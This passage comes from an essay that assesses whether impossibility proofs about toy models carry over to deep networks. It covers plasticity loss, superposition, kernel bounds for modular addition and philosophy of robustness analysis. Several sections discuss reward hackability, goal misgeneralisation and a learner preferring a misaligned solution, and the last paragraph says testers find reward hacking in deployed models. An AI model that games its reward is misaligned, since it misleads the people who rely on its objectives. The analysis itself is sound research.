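Nonlinear functions are not enough either, because the theorem for linear models also applies to a weighted sum of fixed nonlinear features, as in the kernel regime, if the theorem's other premises hold.

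| Model | Function it computes | Learning dynamics | Loss of plasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Linear | Linear | Ruled out by proof |
| Deep linear network | Linear | Nonlinear | Not seen at up to 16 layers |
| Network in the kernel regime | Nonlinear | Linear | Ruled out while the features stay fixed |
| ReLU network that learns features | Nonlinear | Nonlinear | Seen at every depth tested |

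The table shows the dynamics under squared loss. The pattern suggests that only networks that learn nonlinear features lose plasticity. Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025) reach the same view from theory in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, and call plasticity loss a pathology of the feature-learning regime. A network that starts in the kernel regime may still leave it over a long series of tasks.

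### From an explanation to a remedy

Removing the nonlinearity would preserve plasticity, but the network could then compute only linear functions. Lewandowski and colleagues instead blended each activation function φ with a straight line:

φ_α(z) = αz + (1 − α)φ(z)

For ReLU, α is the slope for negative inputs. Networks with larger α kept learning, whether φ was ReLU or a sine wave, but they were generally less accurate than nonlinear networks had been at the start.

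To explain this, the researchers measured each unit's sign entropy. If a unit's output is positive on a share q of inputs, its sign entropy is

−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

Sign entropy is 1 when q is one half and only 0.08 when q is 0.99. A ReLU unit with low sign entropy is either almost always off and passes on hardly any gradient, or almost always on and adds hardly any nonlinearity. Raising α in the ReLU networks raised sign entropy and preserved plasticity, so low sign entropy was a natural explanation for the loss of plasticity.

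The units in the sine networks had high sign entropy, yet the networks still lost plasticity without enough of the linear term. High sign entropy was therefore not sufficient, so the researchers added the condition that the activation function should be close to a straight line.

Deep Fourier features are an attempt to meet both conditions. Every layer passes each value z to both a sine and a cosine. Where one curve is flat the other is steep, so at every z at least one has a slope of at least 0.7 in magnitude. Between −π/4 and π/4, for example, sin z stays within 0.08 of the straight line z, and just outside that range the cosine is equally close to a straight line. The network can compute nonlinear functions while always containing an approximate deep linear network that uses all its weights.

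In a harder test, with random labels on data that no linear model could fit, networks with deep Fourier features memorised the labels for 100 tasks in a row. Lewandowski and colleagues also added the features to ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network. They started with wrong labels on half the training data and removed the errors over ten tasks. The modified network was always among the most accurate on clean test images, with about half as many parameters as the original. It tended to overfit without regularisation, but it trained easily enough to tolerate strong regularisation.

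### Later tests of the explanation

The theorems on plasticity in linear networks cover only a network's ability to fit its training data, but *FIRE*, a 2026 paper on restoring plasticity, still treats it as a fact that linear networks do not lose plasticity. In *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning with Adaptive Linearity Injection* (2025), Razavi Rohani, Chen and colleagues trained deep linear networks on images whose classes swapped labels from task to task. Test accuracy declined even though training accuracy held up. Networks with deep Fourier features also lost test accuracy on this benchmark.

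Lillo and Cheney (2025), in *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning*, varied the negative slope more finely, in a network trained on new image classes in stages. Accuracy peaked at slopes between about 0.6 and 0.9. At slopes near 0, about 45% of units were inactive. Near 1, few units were inactive but accuracy fell again, which Lillo and Cheney attribute to unstable optimisation. A network with a slope near 1 is also almost linear, so it may be unable to represent what the task requires.

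Leaky ReLU, the simpler activation function, sometimes worked better than deep Fourier features, which were derived from the theory. On a series of tasks made from ImageNet photographs, Lillo and Cheney measured average accuracies of 73.7% with ReLU, 76.0% with deep Fourier features and 85.3% with leaky ReLU. Since leaky ReLU had failed in the 2023 experiment, the amount of linearity seems to matter, as well as whether there is any.

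Joudaki and colleagues proved that gradient descent cannot leave two kinds of trap. A frozen unit has a slope of zero on every input, so its incoming weights receive no gradient. Cloned units compute the same value and receive the same gradients, so they stay identical. The proof for clones does not require a nonlinearity, so deep linear networks contain this kind of trap too. These networks must therefore resist plasticity loss either because training seldom leads them into the trap or because clones do them little harm.

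To test the theorem, the researchers enlarged trained networks by copying units. The copies stayed identical under ordinary gradient descent and under Adam, a popular optimiser. In simple networks, a single step with random noise 1% as large as the gradient began to separate them. Vision transformers also left this trapped state after a small disturbance but stayed close to it.

### One attention matrix or two

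Adding linear layers did not cause plasticity loss, but it can determine whether a model generalizes. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu et al., 2025) studies out-of-context reasoning, in which a model connects facts it learned separately. If a language model learns that Alice lives in Paris and speaks French, and that Raul lives in Paris, it may infer that Raul speaks French. If it instead learns that Alice lives in Paris and codes in Java, it may hallucinate that Raul also codes in Java.

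Both effects appeared in five open language models, with only four example people for each pairing. For real pairings of cities and languages, the models nearly always ranked the right answer first. Results for invented pairings were less uniform, but the models beat chance in 17 of 20 cases. Guessing among the five answers of the right kind would give an average rank of 2, counting from 0.

The toy version is a transformer with a single attention layer, which gathers information from earlier tokens and turns it into scores for possible answers. It computes these scores by applying the value matrix and then the output matrix. Theorists often merge the two into one to simplify proofs. Huang and colleagues proved that merging them does not change which functions the model can compute, as long as the two matrices are wide enough.

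They then trained both versions on facts about 80 people in 20 groups of four. The data included one fact about each person, such as a home city. It included the associated fact, such as a language, for only one person per group. Both versions reached zero training loss, but only the one with two matrices also reached zero loss on the missing facts.

A small table of scores shows why. Training fixes three of the entries and leaves t free:

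| | Paris | French |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Raul | 1 | t |

Both models can represent any value of t. With one matrix, gradient descent favours the solution with the smallest sum of squared entries, 3 + t², so t is 0 and the model learns nothing about Raul's language. With two matrices, it favours small weights in both, which amounts to minimising the nuclear norm of their product, the total strength of the separate patterns in the table. Here that is

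√(3 + t² + 2|1 − t|)

The minimum is at t = 1, where Raul's row matches Alice's and a single pattern describes both people. Models with equal expressive power can therefore learn different solutions, because training determines which solution they learn among those that fit.

The negative half of this result has the stronger proof. For the merged model, Huang and colleagues proved that the test loss never falls below the level of guessing, even when training also updates the attention weights, if the starting weights have a certain symmetry. For the model with two matrices, they assumed fixed attention and proved only that training heads towards points that satisfy necessary conditions for the best solution. A theorist who used the merged model for convenience could have proved a correct impossibility result and wrongly applied it to real attention layers.

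### Moving the ReLU's slope from 0 to 1

We can calculate the effect of an interpolation exactly in a simple case of superposition. A ReLU network with rare features benefits from superposition, but a linear network under squared loss does not. Leaky ReLU interpolates between the two by multiplying negative values by a slope a, which is 0 for ReLU and 1 for the linear network.

Suppose two equally important features share one dimension in opposite directions, and are so rare that they almost never occur together. If each direction has squared length s, an active feature with value x comes back as sx. The other output should be 0 but is −asx. The total squared error is

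x²[(1 − s)² + a²s²]

The best choice is s = 1/(1 + a²), which makes the loss 2a²/(1 + a²) times the loss from keeping one feature and dropping the other.

| Slope a | Loss from sharing, relative to dropping a feature |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.78 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 1 |

For features this rare, any bend in the activation function makes superposition worthwhile. The benefit fades smoothly as the slope approaches 1, so there is no critical slope.

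A training experiment could still appear to find a threshold. Near the best solution, the loss curves only (1 − a²)/(1 + a²) times as much in the direction that trades one feature against the other as in the direction that scales both. When the slope a is 0.99, this ratio is about 0.01, so balancing the features takes about a hundred times as long as scaling them. A run that stopped too early might miss the superposition, and the apparent threshold would move if training continued.

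The slope has a different effect on plasticity, a network's ability to keep learning. Lillo and Cheney's best slopes for plasticity were between 0.6 and 0.9, but at 0.8 sharing a dimension avoids only about a fifth of the loss. A slope that preserves plasticity could therefore make superposition less useful to the network.

### Interacting ingredients and misleading remedies

Changing one ingredient at a time can give the wrong answer when ingredients interact. Superposition in the networks of Elhage and colleagues required both a ReLU and rare features, so adding only one of these to a linear network with common features would not have produced it. Removing one ingredient can also mislead when several are each sufficient. For example, superposition can remain after the ReLU is removed from a network with strongly correlated features, but this does not make the ReLU irrelevant in other networks.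 Testing every combination avoids both mistakes, but ten ingredients, each present or absent, require 1,024 experiments.

Plasticity loss also depends on how abruptly the data change. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) notes that earlier studies switched tasks abruptly, and reports that the problem is less serious when tasks change gradually. A researcher who varied only the activation function or only the abruptness of the switches would blame whichever one they varied.

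The effect of dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, also depends on the setting. Joudaki and colleagues found that it helped networks escape from artificial clones but could hinder learning on a changing task. *Activation by Interval-wise Dropout* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that more dropout worsened plasticity loss on randomly labelled digits.

A remedy's success does not confirm the explanation behind it. Park and colleagues designed a variant of dropout that randomly keeps either the positive or the negative part of a unit's input. They proved that in a two-layer network it acts partly as a penalty for differing from a linear network, and it preserved plasticity in their tests. But it also raised accuracy on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, from 43.0% to 51.9% in ordinary training where the task never changed, so some of its benefit must have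 another source.

Razavi Rohani and colleagues let each unit learn how much of a linear term to add where its activation function is flat. This preserved plasticity too, but units close to saturation tended to learn small negative terms. A ReLU with a slope of −0.1 for negative inputs bends more sharply than an ordinary ReLU, so these units had not become more linear. They were just no longer flat, so gradients could pass through. Leaky ReLU and deep Fourier features both make a network more linear and keep gradients flowing, so we cannot tell from their success which effect matters.

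## When an impossibility proof carries over to deep networks

Few deep networks meet every premise of a theorem about a toy model. Researchers therefore have to judge how much an impossibility proof still tells them when some of its premises are false or uncertain. Six tests help:

1. Scope: does the theorem cover every learner that meets a condition, or only one class of model?
2. Premise: does the property the proof uses hold in the deep network, at least approximately?
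3. Stability: does a small violation of a premise weaken the conclusion slightly or destroy it?
4. Definition: does the phenomenon's name mean the same thing in the toy model and the deep network?
5. Independent proof: does the conclusion survive a proof from different premises?
6. Prediction: does the toy model predict quantities that researchers later measure in deep networks?

A theorem's conclusion holds for a deep network if the theorem covers that network, its premises hold exactly, and its terms keep their meaning. The other tests are then unnecessary. When a premise is only roughly true, stability matters, because the conclusion may not survive a small error in the premise. Independent proofs and successful predictions are weaker evidence, but they may be all that is available when a premise is false or nobody can check it.

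### Scope and premises

Mohamadi and colleagues wanted to know why so many different architectures generalize badly on modular addition early in training. Their kernel bound supports the explanation that the task is too hard for any kernel, rather than that these architectures' kernels happen to share a flaw, because it covers every kernel method that treats the numbers alike, regardless of architecture. The same technique gives bounds for sums of more than two numbers. To apply the bound to a new architecture, someone has to check only that it treats the numbers alike and that its kernel stays fixed. The plasticity theorem for deep diagonal linear networks is much narrower, since it doesn't even cover ordinary deep linear networks.

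An impossibility proof that covers every learning method may still not carry over to deep networks if another of its premises is false. According to the no-free-lunch theorem, all learning methods do equally well on unseen inputs when we average over every possible way of labelling them. Neural networks nevertheless generalize well on images and text, where the theorem's premise about the data fails because natural data are far from arbitrary. Simon and colleagues infer that deep learning must rely on structure that its successful applications share.

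Experimenters can often test a premise directly, since they can record every weight. Mohamadi and colleagues measured the kernel during training, using the kernel of the first output as an approximation for networks with many outputs, and found that it barely changed until the network had fitted its training data. The bound can therefore explain poor test performance up to that point, but it does not limit performance afterwards.

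The hackability theorem assumes that the set of policies includes every small variation on some policy. Large networks usually violate this assumption. Suppose an agent chooses among four actions in each of a million states. Specifying an arbitrary policy takes three million numbers, so a network with 100,000 weights cannot produce every small variation on its policy. The same is true of language models, because they have far more possible inputs than weights.

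This can make a difference. Take the earlier example with true rewards (0, 1, 2) and proxy rewards (0, 1.1, 2), which is hackable over the set of all policies. Suppose the agent is a network with a single weight w, which chooses the three actions with probabilities in proportion to

e^(−w), 1, e^w

Raising w always increases both returns. The two rewards therefore rank all of this network's policies in the same order, so the pair is unhackable.

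A network with many weights is unlikely to avoid hackability in this way. If the two returns rise fastest in different directions at even one setting of the weights, some small change from there raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. The two directions would have to coincide at every setting where both returns can still rise. The theorem's conclusion therefore carries over to large networks, even though its premise does not hold for them.

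### Small violations and changes of meaning

The kernel bound also passes the stability test. Suppose a network's predictions on modular addition are close to those of a kernel learner but not identical. As before, measure everything relative to the loss from always answering 0. With p = 97 and half of the triples for training, the kernel learner's expected loss is at least 0.48. If the average squared difference between the two sets of predictions is 0.01, the network's loss is still at least

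(√0.48 − √0.01)² ≈ 0.35

A small departure from the kernel regime thus loosens the bound without destroying it.

The plasticity theorem for linear models gives a gradually weaker guarantee as the loss becomes flatter. Suppose the loss has a curvature of at least μ in every direction, the step size is 0.1 and each task lasts 1,000 steps. D is again the upper limit on how far any task's best weights can be from zero. The theorem then guarantees that the weights end each task within about 0.0001D of the best weights for μ = 0.1, 1.2D for μ = 0.01 and 19D for μ = 0.001. The last two guarantees are nearly useless, but making each task ten times as long offsets a tenfold fall in curvature. Replacing the linear model with a ReLU network violates the theorem's assumptions in a different way, and the theorem gives no bound on the resulting damage.

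Stability can depend on how we state the conclusion. In the earlier example of a leaky ReLU with a negative slope of 0.99, storing two very rare features in one dimension reduces the loss by only about 1% compared with dropping one. "Superposition never helps" is therefore false, but "superposition hardly helps" is still true. So a yes-or-no theorem is worth restating as a claim about the size of the effect before testing its stability.

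A term's definition can change between a proof and the work on deep networks without anyone saying so. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, observe that grokking has no strict definition. Researchers tend to consider an effect more like grokking when the delay is longer, training accuracy is closer to perfect and test accuracy jumps more abruptly. A proof may concern only one of these properties. Similarly, the plasticity theorems concern a network's ability to fit new training data, so the linear networks that later lost test accuracy did not contradict them.

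For superposition, the uncertain term is "feature". In the toy networks, the experimenters chose the features and could count them. Simon and colleagues list a formal definition of the features that networks learn as an open problem. Until there is one, nobody can be sure that a language model represents more features, in the theorem's sense, than it has dimensions.

### Agreement between different models

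Biologists have faced a similar problem. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, recommended studying a complicated system with several models that simplify it in different ways. If the models agree, the result probably doesn't depend on any one model's simplifications. Levins described the truth as the "intersection of independent lies". The philosopher Michael Weisberg later developed this idea, known as robustness analysis. A theorist finds a result that several models share, identifies the structure they have in common, and concludes that this structure produces the result if nothing else interferes. In many models of predators and prey, for example, a poison that harms both species increases the proportion of prey.

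Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that agreement among models proves the result only if we know that at least one of them is true. Otherwise the models may agree because they share a false assumption. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova (2011) raised a related objection, using examples from biology and economics. They argued that theorists rarely replace every doubtful assumption, so their models are seldom independent.

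Jaakko Kuorikoski, Aki Lehtinen and Caterina Marchionni reply that models need not be independent in every respect. They separate a model's core assumptions about causes from assumptions that only make the mathematics manageable. If a result still holds when the second kind are changed, theorists can be more confident that it follows from the core, although they still need other evidence that the core is true. Others defend Levins more cautiously. *Strategies of model building in population genetics* describes robustness analysis as a tool for "if not confirmation, then something near enough", and *Socio-ecological webs and sites of sociality* points out that Levins never intended it to guarantee truth.

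A second proof of the same conclusion adds less support if it shares an uncertain premise with the first. Suppose two proofs share a premise that we believe with credence 0.5, and each has a further premise of its own with credence 0.8. If the premises are independent, each proof applies with probability 0.4, and at least one applies with probability 0.48. Adding more proofs that share the premise could not raise this above 0.5. If the two proofs had shared nothing and each had applied with probability 0.4, the probability that at least one applied would have been 0.64.

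In research on grokking, for example, Gromov's experiments and the theorem of Mohamadi and colleagues both concerned modular arithmetic. Their agreement was therefore no evidence about other tasks, and linear models do grok on some of those. The two results had seemed to support each other strongly because one was an experiment and the other a proof.

The hackability theorem has two proofs, the original and the one in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, which doesn't rely on return being linear in the visit counts. Both assume finitely many states and actions and a fixed discount factor, so their agreement doesn't support these assumptions. Their agreement also adds little confidence in the result for rewards, because nobody doubted the linearity. The second proof is valuable mainly because it extends the result to faulty world models.

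Even with this extension, the two problems are not equivalent. The paper proves that any exploitable pair of world models can be turned into a hackable pair of rewards, but not every hackable pair of rewards can be turned into an exploitable pair of world models. For example, suppose one policy always takes the first action and another always takes the second. One reward is given only for the first action and the other only for the second, so the rewards rank the policies in opposite orders. But a wrong world model cannot change either ranking, because neither the rewards nor the policies depend on the state.

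### When the missing details do not matter

In 2014, Robert Batterman and Collin Rice proposed a different justification for simple models. One of their examples models a fluid as particles that hop between the points of a hexagonal grid and collide according to a few rules. Real molecules don't behave this way, but the model reproduces the large-scale flow of real fluids. They argue that the model explains this flow because physicists can show that most molecular details don't affect it. The grid model and fluids with very different molecules all belong to one class with the same large-scale behavior.

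Marc Lange objected in 2015 that if the model and the fluid simply belong to the same class, this account leaves it unclear why the model explains the fluid and not the reverse. He also argued that the account may reduce to the view it was meant to replace, that a model explains by sharing relevant features with its target.

There is evidence that some behaviours of deep networks don't depend on many of the networks' details. Simon and colleagues describe image generators with different architectures that produced nearly identical images from the same random noise. Networks trained on different data can also develop similar internal representations, even when one is trained on images and another on text, though the measured similarity depends heavily on the method used.

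Superposition in toy networks is more sensitive to the model's details. When researchers changed the activation function, features shared a dimension under quite different conditions. So details that don't affect one behaviour may still affect another. Lange's objection matters less for safety work, where the main question is whether a toy model's conclusion also holds for the deep network, not which of the two explains the other.

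### Predictions that could have failed

An explanation devised after an experiment may fit the results without being of any further use. To illustrate, Jeffares and van der Schaar rounded a network's weights and counted how many were prime numbers. The count tracked test performance during grokking. It also tracked double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again as networks get larger. They do not believe prime numbers cause either effect. A toy model is more trustworthy when it predicts something nobody has yet measured, especially something surprising.

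*Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression* (Li and Sonthalia, 2025), for example, studies linear regression on inputs that vary much more in one direction, the spike, than in any other. Each input is the sum of a spike part and a background part. The target depends on the spike part with strength α_Z and on the background part with strength α_A, and the two strengths can differ. We might expect the model to generalize better when the target's weights are aligned with the spike, because the inputs vary most in that direction.

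The exact formula for the test error shows that this alignment helps only within a certain range. Let c be the number of input dimensions divided by the number of training examples. When c is above 1 and the spike contributes as much total variation as the background, alignment helps if

1/c < α_Z/α_A < 2 − 1/c

For c = 2, alignment helps only when the ratio is between 0.5 and 1.5. Above that range, alignment hurts even though the target depends more strongly on the spike. Li and Sonthalia also trained three-layer ReLU networks on data of this type. Alignment increased the test error when α_Z was 0.1, reduced it when α_Z was 1, and increased it again when α_Z was 10. The linear model correctly predicted both reversals. With only three values tested, the experiment confirms this pattern but not the formula for where the reversals occur.

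Nam and colleagues report a closer quantitative match. A two-layer ReLU network learned many small skills, each requiring it to decide whether the number of 1s in certain positions was odd or even. Some skills came up much more often than others. The toy model represented each skill by the product of two weights, so it predicted the same delayed, then rapid, rise as in deep linear networks. It also predicted that a skill that came up half as often would take twice as long to appear. After the researchers calibrated the model on the first skill, its curves closely matched the network's performance on the others.

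The toy model has the skills built in, so it cannot explain how the network discovered them. Nam and colleagues think the model matches the network because the skills differ enough in frequency for the network to learn them one at a time. The match might not hold for skills of similar frequency.

One of the most useful predictions comes from the theory of very wide networks. It specifies how to adjust the starting weights and learning rates as a network gets wider, so that the best settings for a narrow network stay close to the best for a wide one. Simon and colleagues show this with transformers trained on text. With standard settings, the best learning rate falls as width increases, but with the theoretical adjustments it hardly changes. Developers can therefore tune a small model, using less compute, and apply the results to a large one. The theory strictly applies only to infinitely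 wide networks and does not fully explain why the method works so well at ordinary widths.

Other predictions have been less successful. Kernel-regime theory often appears to overestimate how much data real networks need, because it leaves out feature learning. On modular addition, experiments supported the prediction of Mohamadi and colleagues that the number of pairs a network needs grows roughly as p^(5/3). But the experiments did not show gradient descent arriving at Gromov's solution, as Gromov had reported.

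A successful prediction supports a theorem only if both concern the same quantity. Deep linear networks can predict when a ReLU network will learn each skill, but they don't reliably predict whether it will use superposition.

### What drives the proof

Impossibility proofs differ in what makes the outcome impossible. The linear superposition proof depends on a limit to what a model can represent, because all the information has to pass through m numbers. The plasticity theorem concerns what training reaches. Friedl and colleagues' lemma depends on the data, because no training situation distinguishes the intended goal from the proxy. The hackability and minimax regret theorems concern how objectives relate to each other. The kernel bound depends on both representation and data, because fixed features limit what the model can represent and a few examples give little information about the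 rest of the table.

Proofs about data and objectives should carry over more readily, because they do not depend on the architecture. If a developer replaces a small ReLU network with a large transformer, CoinRun levels with the coin always at the end still do not distinguish the two goals, and a reward that omits two of the three rooms still omits them. By contrast, changing the activation function is enough to invalidate the linear superposition proof.

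Friedl and colleagues' lemma and the hackability theorem apply to so many systems partly because they prove only that a bad outcome is possible. The minimax regret theorem proves more, but it assumes that training finds a nearly optimal policy. Whether that assumption holds depends on the architecture and the optimiser, which the proof leaves out.

The general pattern also has counterexamples. The no-free-lunch theorem is about what can be inferred from data, yet it implies little about networks trained on natural data. A proof about objectives can fail if the network can represent too few policies, as the network with one weight shows.

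Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues give a reason to doubt reassuring arguments about data. Suppose the training data do distinguish the intended solution from a misaligned one, and the intended solution fits them better. One might expect a learner to choose it. In Bayesian inference, however, a learner weighs fit against complexity. After n examples, it prefers the solution with the lowest value of approximately

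nℓ + λ log n

where ℓ is the average loss per example and λ measures complexity. Suppose the misaligned solution has a loss 0.01 higher but a λ that is 10 lower. The learner then favours the misaligned solution until it has seen about 9,100 examples. The intended solution wins eventually, but a developer may stop before then. It is uncertain whether gradient descent makes the same trade-off.

Some limits on representation carry over exactly. Many language models compute scores for more than 100,000 possible tokens from a few thousand numbers in the final layer. Those scores can vary in only a few thousand independent directions, no matter how many nonlinear layers come earlier. The rank argument in the linear superposition proof therefore applies to these models, but the proof's conclusion does not, because language models are not trained with squared loss on these scores.

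### Applying the tests to five theorems

| Test | Linear superposition proof | Kernel bound for modular addition | Minimax regret theorem | Hackability theorem | Plasticity theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any model with a linear readout from m numbers | Any kernel method that treats the numbers alike | Any policy close to the optimum | Almost any pair of rewards, over a rich set of policies | Linear models and one type of deep linear network |
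| Premise | Often false: losses differ and features are correlated | True early in training, false later | Uncertain: needs a strong adversary and a correct reward | False for most networks, but a weaker condition is enough | False once features change |
| Stability | Good for a slight bend in the activation, poor for a new loss | Good | Good: the bound grows in step with the adversary's error | Good, unless the network can represent very few policies | Good for weaker curvature, unknown for nonlinearity |
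| Definition | Unclear, since nobody can list a language model's features | Concerns squared loss, not accuracy | Limits lost return, not which goal the agent learns | Concerns rankings, not what training does | Concerns fitting new data, not test accuracy |
| Independent proof | No: other losses and data reverse the conclusion | No, but experiments agree | No | Yes, though the proofs share several premises | Partly, from a theory of training traps |
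| Prediction | Good in toy networks, mixed in language models | Good: kernels change after the data are fitted | Right direction in grid worlds, but no thresholds | None about frequency | Mixed: added linearity helps, but not always as predicted |
| Verdict | Does not carry over to most deep networks | Carries over to early training on this task | Carries over if training finds a strong enough adversary | Carries over as a warning that hacking is possible | Does not carry over, but suggests better designs |

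The verdict on each theorem depends on which tests it fails and how serious those failures are, rather than on how many tests it passes. The plasticity theorem has led to useful ideas, for example, but its guarantee still doesn't apply to a ReLU network that learns features. Failing the premise test matters less when a weaker premise leads to the same conclusion, as with hackability.

The verdicts can also change. If researchers found a reliable way to measure regret in open-ended tasks, the minimax regret theorem would become much more useful without any change to its proof. A theorem about superposition that used a language model's actual loss would deserve more weight than the linear one, even if it covered only the final layer.

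### Whether toy phenomena are worth explaining

A theorem may carry over to deep networks and still describe an effect that seldom matters in practice. Jeffares and van der Schaar make this objection to much of the research on grokking, double descent and the lottery ticket hypothesis. According to the lottery ticket hypothesis, a large network contains a much smaller one that could have learned the task equally well by itself. By June 2025, the papers that introduced these three topics had more than 7,000 citations between them.

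The evidence that these effects matter little in practice is strongest for grokking. Most examples come from small algorithmic datasets, and researchers have generally had to greatly increase the initial weights to produce it on other kinds of data. Double descent tends to disappear with ordinary regularisation. Small subnetworks seem to exist, but finding them usually requires training the full network first, which removes the benefit of training a smaller one. A separate explanation for each effect may therefore be of little use to people who build AI systems.

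Jeffares and van der Schaar recommend that researchers keep studying these effects, but use them to test broader theories of how networks learn. For instance, the discovery that rounding errors had stopped some networks from grokking led to a more stable version of the function that caused them.

At the same 2025 conference, Nam and colleagues were more optimistic about toy models. They explain several effects by the way layers amplify each other's learning, which is the kind of broad theory Jeffares and van der Schaar ask for. However, Nam and colleagues also want theorists to prioritize the interaction between layers over nonlinear activations until they have fully explored its limits. Superposition and plasticity loss already show some of those limits, because changing the activation function can produce or prevent either.

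Simon and colleagues defend solvable models more generally against the objection that such models are far too primitive to explain a large language model. They reply that a theory of one component can be useful before anyone understands the whole, as the method for transferring learning rates shows. They also expect a successful theory of realistic networks to fail in many small or specially constructed cases. If so, a counterexample in a toy network would not necessarily refute the theory, nor would a proof about one necessarily support it.

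The theory that Jeffares and van der Schaar propose is meant mainly to predict average behaviour accurately, and less to give strict guarantees for the worst case. That is sensible for training networks efficiently but less satisfactory for alignment, where a rare failure may cause most of the harm. The possibility of such failures also weakens the argument that grokking is unimportant because it is uncommon. Jeffares and van der Schaar can accept this point, since they count benefits to society, as well as better performance, as useful.

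Still, someone who wants to spend safety research money on grokking should explain how a delayed change in behaviour could occur in a system people use. They wouldn't need to make such an argument for reward hacking, because testers already find it in deployed models.
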